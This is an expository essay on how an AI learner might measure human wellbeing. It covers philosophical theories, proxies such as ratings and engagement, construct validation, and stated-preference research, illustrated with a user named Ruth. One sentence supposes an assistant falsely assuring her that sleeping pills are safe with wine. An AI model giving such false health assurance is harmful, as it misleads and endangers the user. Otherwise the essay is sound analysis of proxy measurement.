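# Measuring human wellbeing for an AI learner: what could count as evidence

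## What wellbeing is, and what a learner can observe of it

Wellbeing is what is good for a person in itself, or how well that person's life is going for them. Philosophers also call it welfare or prudential value. The words "for them" distinguish what is good for the person from what is morally good or good for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to a development charity, which may be morally good and have good effects for other people, but may or may not be good for the giver. The words "in itself" exclude whatever matters only as a means, such as money. People often use "wellbeing" to mean health, but in the philosophical sense health is at most one part of it.

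Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) report in *Positive Alignment* that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and they argue that developers should make human flourishing a technical target alongside safety. To benefit these people, a system needs some idea of what is good for them. A learner is an AI system that forms or adjusts this idea from data about people. It observes wellbeing only through proxies, which are observable things that stand in for wellbeing, such as star ratings, clicks, heart rates, survey answers and hospital records.

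How good a proxy is depends partly on what it stands in for, and philosophers do not agree on what that is.

### Four theories of wellbeing

Most discussions start from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), which sorts theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. But quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share no obvious feeling that anyone could add up. Parfit suggested that they are all pleasures because people want them while having them. This stretches the word "pleasure" to include some painful states. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to a confused euphoria, and on this version of hedonism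 the torment was the better state for him.

The more famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences they valued most, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), 76.9% of the professional philosophers surveyed said they would not enter the machine and 13.3% said they would. Hedonists can answer that the intuition against the machine is unreliable, and the Stanford entry warns against dismissing their theory after a quick look at this one example.

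Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this view, the experience machine doesn't give people a good life, because someone who wants to write a novel does not merely want the experience of writing one. Deciding which desires count is difficult. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so a sensible desire theory counts only desires about one's own life.

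Parfit also imagined a drug that gives its user an intense desire for another dose every morning. The supply never runs out, and the injection is neither pleasant nor painful. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that making someone an addict benefits them. Parfit found it more plausible to count only global desires, which are about a life, or part of one, considered as a whole. Few people would want that addiction for their lives, however strongly they wanted the next dose. Other philosophers count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. They then have to decide whether counting blades of grass is good for John Rawls's imagined mathematician, who knows all the options and still wants to do it.

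Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not people want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent; his examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation and loss of liberty. The usual objection is that it is élitist to claim that something is good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some theorists reply by adding autonomy to the list, while others count an item as good for someone only if that person also enjoys or wants it.

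A fourth theory is that wellbeing is life satisfaction, a person's own overall judgement of how their life is going. It is more popular among social scientists and policymakers than among philosophers. People usually report their life satisfaction in surveys as a number from 0 to 10. Plant (2023), in *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that this is actually a form of desire theory, because people can judge their lives only by comparing them with how they want them to go. He also thinks the theory is false. It implies that someone with a very good life who decides today that all that matters is being King of England now has a very bad one, even though nothing else has changed. It also implies that infants and many animals have no wellbeing, because they cannot judge their lives as a whole.

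These theories agree about many lives, but they disagree about a case that Weijers (2017), in *Deceived Businessman*, takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Two businessmen lead lives that feel exactly the same to them, and both die content. One was right about his life, while the people around the other deceived him. For example, the deceived man's wife might have been unfaithful for years without his ever suspecting it.

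Hedonism implies that the two lives were equally good. A desire theorist says that the second went worse because the man wanted a faithful wife and did not have one. An objective list theorist agrees that it went worse but, as Parfit explains, holds that deception is bad in itself and that this is why people do not want it. The two theorists would disagree about a husband who did not care. On the plain life satisfaction theory, the deceived man's life went well, since he judged it a success. Wayne Sumner, the theory's leading defender, avoids this result by not counting satisfaction that the truth would have destroyed.

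Experts do not agree on which theory of wellbeing is correct, so a developer who wants to build the correct one into a learner has no consensus to rely on. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 53.2% of the philosophers who answered the question on wellbeing accepted or leaned towards an objective list, 18.6% desire satisfaction and 12.7% hedonism. The public seems to lean differently. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues gave people short biographies of a painter named Richard and asked them to rate how well his life had gone for him, from 1 to 7. The biographies varied in how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and how much he achieved. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect. The paper also describes earlier experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a cheerful man whose family and friends secretly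 despise him. Participants judged his life mostly by his cheerfulness, though the deception affected their answers more when they were asked whether he had a "good life" than when they were asked whether he was "happy".

### Constituents, causes and symptoms

A learner may not need to settle on a theory of wellbeing before measuring it. Taylor (2015), in *The markers of wellbeing*, makes an argument about national statistics that also applies here. He defines a marker as anything that is part of wellbeing, reliably produces it, or reliably indicates it. Theorists who disagree about which of these relations holds can still agree that the marker is worth measuring. His example is health, which many objective lists count as a part of wellbeing. For a hedonist it is a cause, since healthy people tend to be happier, and for a desire theorist it is both something people want and a help in getting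 other things they want.

The meaning of a survey answer also depends on the theory of wellbeing. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with life at 8 out of 10. For a life satisfaction theorist, the judgement behind that number is her wellbeing, and the number is a direct report of it. A hedonist would treat her satisfaction as one pleasant state among many; Plant compares relying on it alone to caring only about happiness on Tuesdays. A list theorist would treat the 8 as an indirect sign that her friendships and work may be going well.

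Agreeing on what to measure does not mean agreeing on what to change. Increasing a constituent of wellbeing increases wellbeing, other things being equal, and increasing a cause usually does too. Increasing a symptom may have no effect, as when someone smiles for a photograph. By a "reliable" marker, Taylor means only one that works most of the time and in a variety of settings. He mentions religion, which some studies link to higher wellbeing but which has been very bad for members of certain cults.

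People can also come to treat a proxy as the thing it was meant to measure. Bronsteen and colleagues, drawing on Sumner's history of the subject, describe how this happened with preferences. Twentieth-century economists began using preferences as a stand-in for happiness because choices can be observed, whereas happiness seemed impossible to measure. Over the decades, economists and philosophers forgot this reason and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as wellbeing itself.

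A learner may not be able to work out the right theory of wellbeing from data alone. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) distinguishes theories of what wellbeing is from theories of what accompanies it. Large datasets are useful for the second kind. They can show that people who sleep badly also rate their lives lower and see less of their friends, but they can't show whether wellbeing consists in sleeping well, being satisfied with life, seeing friends, or none of these. The paper also reports that philosophers disagree about whether such patterns are relevant to what wellbeing is. Some would revise a theory of wellbeing when measurements keep going against it, as they would a scientific theory, while others think only argument and thought experiments can decide the question.

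### Five kinds of evidence about one person

A learner can observe five kinds of possible evidence about wellbeing, and one person can supply all five within a month. For example, Ruth's partner recently left her, and she has talked to an AI assistant every night since.

She rates the conversations highly, and those ratings are stated preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want, would choose or would rate higher, including requests and answers to questions such as which of two replies is better.

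She also keeps returning to the assistant, which is evidence about her choices and use. An economist might infer a revealed preference from her choices, meaning a ranking of options that puts the assistant above television or phoning her sister. The company's logs contain her engagement, which is the recorded use of a product: clicks, replies, time spent and return visits.

Ruth's smartwatch tracks her heart rate through the conversations and the following night. Researchers study such bodily signals, along with faces, voices and brain activity, mainly as clues to affect, which is how good or bad a person feels at a given time.

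Ruth then fills in a wellbeing survey. Plant lists three topics such surveys cover: how people feel, how they judge their lives overall, and how meaningful they think their lives are. Finally, Ruth appears in health statistics, because she saw her doctor about not sleeping. Institutional records like these also cover income, employment and deaths, and agencies usually keep them for their own purposes.

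None of this settles whether the assistant is good for Ruth. A hedonist would ask how she feels over the whole day, including the mornings. A desire theorist would ask what she wants for her life now, which may include both getting over her partner by the summer and talking about him every night at eleven. A list theorist would ask whether she still sees her friends. A life satisfaction theorist would ask Ruth how her life is going, and might worry about what she doesn't know.

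### Three uses of the same measure

The company behind the assistant could use this evidence in three ways. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, mentions using a measure of benefit or harm to assess a system and to train it. A third use, between these two, is to let the learner reason from the measure. These uses place different demands on a measure, and psychometricians, who study how to measure psychological attributes, judge its validity (how well it tracks what it is meant to measure) for a stated use.

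A training signal is a score that developers train a learner to raise. In a common method, people rank alternative replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they ranked higher. Laukkonen and colleagues note that this method works the same way whatever values lie behind the rankings. A training signal has to be plentiful, and developers must be able to trace it to particular behaviour. Ruth's star ratings easily meet both conditions, while a yearly health statistic meets neither. The signal must also keep tracking wellbeing while the learner works to raise it, which is a hard condition to meet.

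Used for inference, the same data are clues to something the learner cannot observe. Suppose that the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that the nightly talks are helping Ruth and that they are not. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that people give the top mark 90% of the time when such talks help and 70% of the time when they do not. Ruth gives the top mark. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the talks are helping is now

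(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56.

The rating has raised the learner's estimate from 50% to 56%. As a training signal, the same top mark would have counted as full success. Inference can use a noisy or biased measure as long as someone knows roughly how it is noisy or biased, because the 90% and the 70% depend on that knowledge. Inference also allows the learner to remain uncertain. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* mentions agents that stay uncertain among several possible goals as one approach to the problem of systems that learn the wrong goal.

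For an after-the-fact check, the developer keeps a measure out of training and looks at it later. Speed matters much less, so a survey six months later or a set of health records will do. The measure must be sensitive enough to detect a real change, and the developer needs to compare users with similar people who did not use the assistant, since Ruth might have recovered anyway. The measure must also be independent of whatever the training rewarded, a condition that is easy to break. *Positive AI* (2023) describes a growing movement of scholars who want AI systems to optimise measures of wellbeing, and a standards review that also recommends wellbeing frameworks for evaluating such systems. If the company had trained its assistant to raise survey answers, a later rise in Ruth's answers would show that the training had worked, but not whether she was better off.

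## How a measure of wellbeing is tested

Before the company uses Ruth's survey answers for any of these purposes, it needs some reason to think they track her wellbeing. Anyone can check a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight, but there is no known amount of wellbeing to check a survey against.

Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and they usually address it through construct validation, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that researchers suppose people have but can observe only indirectly, through test answers and other behaviour. To find out whether a test measures a construct, researchers predict what patterns the scores would show if it did, then check for those patterns.

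### Why one criterion is not enough

An older method compares a test with a criterion, an outcome the tester already cares about. An employer can give applicants a test with wooden blocks and later see whether the high scorers do the job better. The usual summary is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship.

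This suits the employer, who cares about the job and not about the blocks. It works less well when the criterion is itself an imperfect sign of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of "compulsive rigidity" based on whether patients count the dots in a drawing. Researchers check it against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. Similarly, the company could check Ruth's answers against her sister's opinion of how Ruth is doing, but it would then need to know how good that opinion is.

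A measure can also turn out to be better than the criterion researchers first used to judge it. People's first reason to trust a column of mercury was that it rose when things felt hotter. The mercury proved more consistent than touch, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later worked out why heat makes mercury expand. People now trust a thermometer over their sense of touch when the two differ.

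### Building a case from many predictions

Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example of how the evidence accumulates. Scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

The scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than three comparison groups. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which would be odd if the test measured ambition. Anxiety seems to explain the scores better than ambition does, although no single result proves it.

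Psychologists call evidence that a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing convergent evidence. For a wellbeing survey, this could be agreement with friends' ratings. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure differs from measures of other things, and a low correlation between survey scores and people's general habit of giving high marks would be an example. Predictive evidence shows that a measure helps to forecast something later, as it would if low scores in March helped to predict who sought treatment for depression by September.

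All these predictions come from a theory. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that link a construct to other constructs and to observable things. They think the construct gets its meaning from these laws, so people will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws about it.

A higher correlation is not always better. A scale of attitudes to the church should separate churchgoers from other people, but if it separated them perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes. Greater stability is not always better either. A measure of intelligence should give much the same result a month later, but a measure of mood that never changed would be faulty.

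Failed predictions are harder to interpret. If people who have just lost their jobs score no lower on a new wellbeing survey, the survey may not measure wellbeing, job loss may do less harm than the researchers thought, or the study may have been badly run. Cronbach and Meehl describe the researcher's choice of what to revise as a gamble. For people who only want to use the test, they consider negative evidence from a proper study a reason to stop using it.

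Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, instead of just declaring it valid. Squaring the correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of variation they have in common. In their example, a test of creativity correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, and 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they define as irrelevant to creativity. Tentatively, then, at least 36% of the variation in test scores reflects creativity and at least 16% does not. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed this advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

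### Separating the attribute from the method

Two measures can agree because they share a method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes an early study in which schoolchildren rated one another. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings mostly reflected how children rate each other, perhaps how much they liked a classmate overall.

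Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to measure several attributes by several methods, and to lay out all the correlations in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of their examples comes from a study by Burwen and Campbell, who measured people's attitudes to their fathers, bosses and peers, both by interview and by a checklist of descriptive traits. These are the correlations between the two methods, with those for the same attitude in bold:

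| | Father, by interview | Boss, by interview | Peers, by interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Father, by checklist** | **0.40** | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| **Boss, by checklist** | 0.19 | **−0.10** | −0.03 |
| **Peers, by checklist** | 0.27 | 0.11 | **0.23** |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a matrix. The bold numbers should be well above zero. Each bold number should exceed the others in its row and column, because those pairs share neither attribute nor method. Each should also exceed the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method. Finally, the attributes should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

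The measures of attitude to fathers pass the two easier tests. The measures of attitude to bosses fail the first, because the interview and checklist results show no agreement. Within the interviews, attitude to fathers correlated 0.64 with attitude to bosses and 0.65 with attitude to peers. Since peers have no authority, the correlation between fathers and bosses is weak evidence of a general attitude to authority. Most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske examined had similar problems.

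A measure can also fail by correlating too strongly with a measure of something else. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, generally no more strongly than with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. These correlations gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. A developer who scored wellbeing from people's messages could have the same problem if the score tracked a cheerful writing style.

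Psychologists have used the method on wellbeing. Lucas, Diener and Suh (1996), in *Discriminant validity of well-being measures*, collected questionnaires on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, self-esteem and optimism, along with ratings by people who knew the participants. They found that life satisfaction can be distinguished from both positive and negative feelings. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) reports that people's ratings of their own wellbeing are as valid as other people's ratings of it, but that only about a third of the variation in any single indicator is valid. Even that figure depends on agreement among raters, so a mistake that someone shared with all her friends would count as valid.

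Researchers now often fit statistical models to try to separate the attribute being measured from the method used to measure it. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to reach a solution, and specialists disagree on which version to use.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

A correlation can be low simply because the measures are noisy. If Ruth rates her life at 6 before lunch and 7 after, and nothing has changed, the difference is random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error, and researchers often estimate it by giving the same measure twice.

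Random error pulls correlations towards zero. Charles Spearman, an early psychologist of intelligence, worked out how to correct for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For example, a wellbeing survey with a reliability of 0.7 might correlate 0.35 with friends' ratings that have a reliability of 0.6. The corrected correlation is

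0.35 / √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.54.

These measures are so noisy that even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.65. The underlying correlation is therefore probably higher than the observed 0.35.

*An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that increasing the number of observations does not narrow the gap between the observed and true correlations, so a company with a hundred million users would only get a very precise estimate of 0.35. Schumacker notes in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* that the correction does not improve the measures either. It helps researchers tell whether two things are unrelated or just badly measured, but anyone predicting the friends' ratings from the survey would still have to rely on a correlation of 0.35.

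The formula also works only if the two measures' errors are unrelated. If Ruth and her friends all answer on the evening of a funeral, the same gloom lowers everyone's ratings. If such shared errors contribute 0.10 of the observed 0.35, the correct result would be 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.39, instead of 0.54.

Nor does reliability guarantee validity. Someone who answers 8 every time out of politeness is giving very consistent answers.

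### Must wellbeing cause the scores?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, on which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may help researchers find out whether a test meets these conditions, but they don't make it valid.

Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Primacy of theory?*, recount one argument for this view. If someone measures a set of rods that all have the same length, there is no variation and so no correlation to calculate, but the metre stick still measures length. *The end of construct validity* gives another argument, about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned. Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, measures of phlogiston were valid until chemists abandoned the theory. Borsboom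 and his colleagues would say that those measures were never valid, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

The causal definition rules out some possible measures of wellbeing, such as income. More money may make Ruth better off, but being better off does not usually raise her salary, so her income might be a useful clue to her wellbeing without being a measure of it. A life satisfaction survey is a better candidate, at least as a measure of satisfaction, because her satisfaction probably does affect the number she gives.

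Testing is harder if wellbeing is an objective list of goods, such as friendship, knowledge and health, because there may be no single attribute behind all the answers. Researchers could measure each good, but they would have to construct the total themselves, using weights they had chosen.

Borsboom's definition gives a developer the useful exercise of describing how a change in Ruth's wellbeing would lead her to tap the fifth star instead of the fourth. But it still requires a theory. Ramminger and Jacobs argue that Cronbach and Meehl need a theory to predict correlations, while Borsboom and his colleagues need one to explain how people arrive at their answers.

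### The charge of avoiding theory

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept construct validation in principle. In this method, researchers start with a plausible account of the construct, check that people's answers correlate as expected, and see whether the scores fit with what else they know. Alexandrova and Haybron object that wellbeing researchers are "theory avoidant" in practice, because they run the statistical tests carefully but give little thought to what wellbeing is.

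One result is that weak measures can pass. Almost everything to do with wellbeing correlates with almost everything else, and nearly any finding can seem like common sense. People say both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't. If one measure correlated more strongly with relationships than with money, and another did the reverse, reviewers could easily find both patterns plausible, even if only one of the measures was any good.

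The standards for agreement are not very demanding either. The creators of a popular life satisfaction scale compared it with interviewers' ratings of how active 53 elderly people in Illinois remained and how inclined they were to direct their own learning. The correlation was 0.43, which is adequate by the field's standards, though somebody could surely be satisfied with life without being active or inclined to direct their own learning.

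Alexandrova and Haybron also discuss a dispute over whether to measure wellbeing by asking people to evaluate their lives or by asking about their feelings. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because these correlate more strongly with income, good government and freedom. But if hedonism is true, wellbeing may not be very sensitive to those things. In data from a global survey, feelings correlated more strongly than life evaluations with whether people had friends to count on, were treated with respect and had learned something new the day before. These seem at least as relevant to how well someone's life is going. The correlations alone cannot show which measure is better, because researchers must first decide which correlations a good measure should have.

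Their last example is a mood questionnaire. Its creators shortened a long list of English mood words using factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or tranquillity. The result may be an efficient summary of English mood words, but someone designing a measure of happiness from scratch would be unlikely to choose alertness over joy.

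Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to assess a measure's "normative validity", meaning whether it reflects the aspects of its construct that are important for wellbeing. They suggest that validation papers should at least discuss this briefly, and that a measure should be judged less favourably if its construct isn't important under any theory of wellbeing. They admit that they illustrate the problem but don't document how common it is. Still, the two questionnaires they criticise are among the most widely used in the field.

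### Can data correct a theory of wellbeing?

Researchers had to make thermometers before they had a finished theory of heat. They began with rough instruments and vague ideas, and used each to improve the other. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Defenders of construct validation think wellbeing researchers can do the same, without first settling the philosophy of wellbeing.

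Lange and Grünbaum imagine a team that believes students' wellbeing consists in developing their talents and intellectual abilities, and that builds a survey about self-discovery. The team predicts that high scorers will spend more time with friends and have better emotional health, but they spend less time with friends and are no healthier emotionally. A hedonist's rival survey fits the evidence much better. If this kept happening, the first team would have some reason to revise its theory, or would at least need good reasons to keep it.

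This would not persuade the philosophers who think that only argument and thought experiments can settle what wellbeing is. One of them, Fred Feldman, says satisfaction surveys would "still be measuring the wrong thing" even if all their minor flaws were fixed. Lange and Grünbaum object that construct validation cannot answer a sceptic like Feldman. It gives people confidence in a measure by testing the instrument and the theory together, and Feldman does not accept that the theory can be tested this way.

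Alexandrova has suggested a compromise in which researchers can use data to revise theories of wellbeing for particular groups, such as children, but not general theories like hedonism. Lange and Grünbaum doubt that this helps, because a convinced hedonist would insist on a hedonistic theory of child wellbeing too, and would use the data only to fill in the details.

They conclude that if data can overturn a theory of wellbeing, researchers risk neglecting the fact that wellbeing is a matter of value, but if it cannot, philosophers have to settle what wellbeing is by themselves, and they have not managed to agree. The objection seems right about the largest disputes, since it is hard to see what correlation would persuade someone to enter the experience machine. It is weaker against narrower claims, because researchers can still test whether a survey tracks how satisfied people are without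 deciding how much satisfaction matters.

### What a learner can conclude from agreement

Agreement among proxies for wellbeing is stronger evidence when the proxies are independent, but a learner's proxies can share a cause. Ruth's high ratings, nightly visits and long conversations all seem to indicate that the assistant is helping her, but loneliness could produce all three.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, one top mark raised the probability that the talks were helping Ruth from 50% to 56%. Ten top marks with independent errors would raise it to about 93%. But if whatever led Ruth to give the first top mark also led her to give the other nine, the probability should stay at 56%. A learner that wrongly treated the marks as independent would become very confident from what is really one piece of evidence.

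Shared errors can also make bad evidence look better, so a developer who picks the set of proxies that agree most may pick the worse set. Suppose ten proxies each get a third of their variation from wellbeing and the rest from error. If the errors are independent, any two proxies correlate only 0.33, but 83% of the variation in the average of all ten comes from wellbeing. If half of the error is common to all ten, the correlation between any two rises to 0.67, but wellbeing's share of the variation in the average falls to 48%.

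The developer would do better to choose proxies that are likely to go wrong in different ways. Campbell and Fiske recommend varying the data sources, the situations and the observers' roles. That might mean adding the opinion of Ruth's sister and asking Ruth some questions well away from the app. The developer should also measure what it worries it might confuse with wellbeing, such as loneliness and fondness for the product.

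These precautions help the learner find out what its proxies have in common, but not whether that common element is wellbeing. Suppose the assistant reliably cheers Ruth up, while she gradually stops seeing her friends. Data from another million users might show how often this happens, but would not show whether those users are better off.

Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this problem, using aggressiveness as an example. If one person uses the word to mean open attacks on others, and another also includes hidden hostility, the same results may persuade one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. People who reject the theory behind a test cannot accept its validation and have to validate the test for themselves. A company that has validated its measure of wellbeing against people's feelings has therefore validated it only for hedonists, who think wellbeing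 consists of feeling good.

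## What people say they want: stated preferences and ratings

When Ruth gives a conversation five stars, she is stating a preference. Economists were collecting stated preferences long before chatbot ratings existed, mostly to find out how much people value things that nobody sells, and they have argued for decades about whether to believe the answers.

### Putting a price on what nobody sells

Economists usually infer the value of something from what people pay for it, but that doesn't work for a clean coastline that most people will never visit. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a change, such as a programme to prevent oil spills, and ask people how much they would pay for it, or whether they would vote for it at a certain cost. The method became legally contested after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, because Americans who had never been to Alaska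 said they would have paid to prevent the damage.

One problem is hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to say they would pay more than they actually would. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy et al., 2005) compared hypothetical with real payments across 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but in some studies people promised several times what others actually paid. Because the ratio varies, researchers can't correct for the bias by dividing every stated amount by 1.35.

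Another problem is insensitivity to scope, which means people give much the same answer however large the benefit is. William Desvousges and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is 4 cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

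Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their answers express how they feel about that picture. Defenders of contingent valuation instead pointed out that the survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, and that someone thinking in percentages could reasonably regard all three as small.

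A panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reported on the method to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in 1993. It concluded that careful surveys could produce estimates reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point in assessing damages. The panel said interviewers should preferably talk to people face to face. They should also describe the programme accurately, ask for a yes or no vote at a stated cost, remind people that paying would leave them less to spend on other things, and ask them afterwards why they voted as they did. If the answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage, the panel would presume the survey was unreliable.

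Ruth's star ratings meet almost none of these conditions. She gives up nothing to add a star, and nobody reminds her what else she could have done with the evening. The scale also leaves her little room to show scope, or how large a benefit was. She might give five stars both to a good soup recipe and to the conversation that finally persuaded her to see a doctor.

### Preferences as evidence of what is good for someone

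Even a perfect survey would only reveal what people prefer, which may not be what is good for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that people often care about things other than their own interests, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that wellbeing is not the satisfaction of preferences. But they think welfare economics can do without that theory, because it needs preferences only as evidence of wellbeing. Preferences are reliable evidence when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

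Ruth could fail to meet these conditions in several ways. She might rate the assistant highly because she wants the company to keep it running for other lonely people. She might believe its false assurance that her sleeping pills are safe with wine. She might know all the relevant facts and still misjudge whether going over the breakup every night is helping. People who have had little for a long time may also stop wanting more.

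These conditions affect how much a learner can infer from a rating. In the earlier example, Ruth's top mark raised the probability that the talks were helping only from 50% to 56%. She is a better judge of whether a recipe worked. Suppose that people give the top mark to 90% of good recipes and 20% of bad ones. Starting from 50% again, her top mark would raise the probability that the recipe was good to

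(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, objects that this defence of welfare economics is incomplete because it doesn't show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough. That is hard to show without another measure of wellbeing to check the preferences against.

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by counting only informed preferences. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the view that wellbeing consists in satisfying them. Hausman's *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012) argues that even informed and rational preferences are not enough. Both views give a developer reason to inform Ruth before asking what she wants. They differ over whether she could know everything relevant and still want something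 bad for her. On Fumagalli's view, this may be impossible, at least when the preference is about her own life.

### Do people choose what they expect to make them happy?

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested how closely choice and expected happiness match. They surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one question, people said which of two jobs they thought they would choose, and which they thought would give them a happier life. The first job paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours left time for only about six.

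Across the study, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Agreement was highest when the students chose between an apple and an orange. Only 5% of those who expected a difference in happiness chose the fruit they thought would make them less happy. Agreement was much lower for decisions that resembled major ones in their lives. When the choice was between following their interests and taking a more practical career path, 35% of those who expected a difference chose the practical path even though they thought following their interests would make them happier.

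People also gave money more weight when choosing than when predicting their happiness. In the Denver survey about the two jobs, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the opposite. The same pattern appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, including time, friends and visiting family.

Asking people both which option they would choose and which would make them happier may have encouraged them to give different answers. When Benjamin and colleagues asked each person only one question, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

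The researchers also asked students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other eleven raised this only to 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, with smaller contributions from a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that choices like these are not mistakes, and that researchers have misunderstood what people want. A hedonist would say that someone who takes the less happy job has chosen badly for herself. On a desire theory, the happiness question may mislead because it leaves out other things she wants. The study cannot show which theory is right. It also used hypothetical choices and predicted happiness, so nobody took either job or found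 out how it felt.

### Letting people weight the parts of a good life

If people want more than happiness, a measure of wellbeing could include the other things they want and let them say how much each one matters. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) propose such an index in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics, ranging from health and freedom from pain to having a meaningful life. They then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed on a few aspects over the next four years. For example, one option might offer somewhat better health but slightly lower social status than the other.

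From these choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each aspect. A government could then survey people about their lives and calculate

index = (weight 1 × level of aspect 1) + (weight 2 × level of aspect 2) + …

In the choices about people's own lives, the overall wellbeing of oneself and one's family got the highest weight, 0.46. Being a good person who lives by one's values got 0.40, a meaningful life 0.32, freedom from stress 0.25 and freedom from anxiety 0.13. If Ruth's life becomes more meaningful and more stressful by equal amounts on the survey's scale, the index goes up, because 0.32 is more than 0.25. The weights for power over other people and high social status were close to zero or negative.

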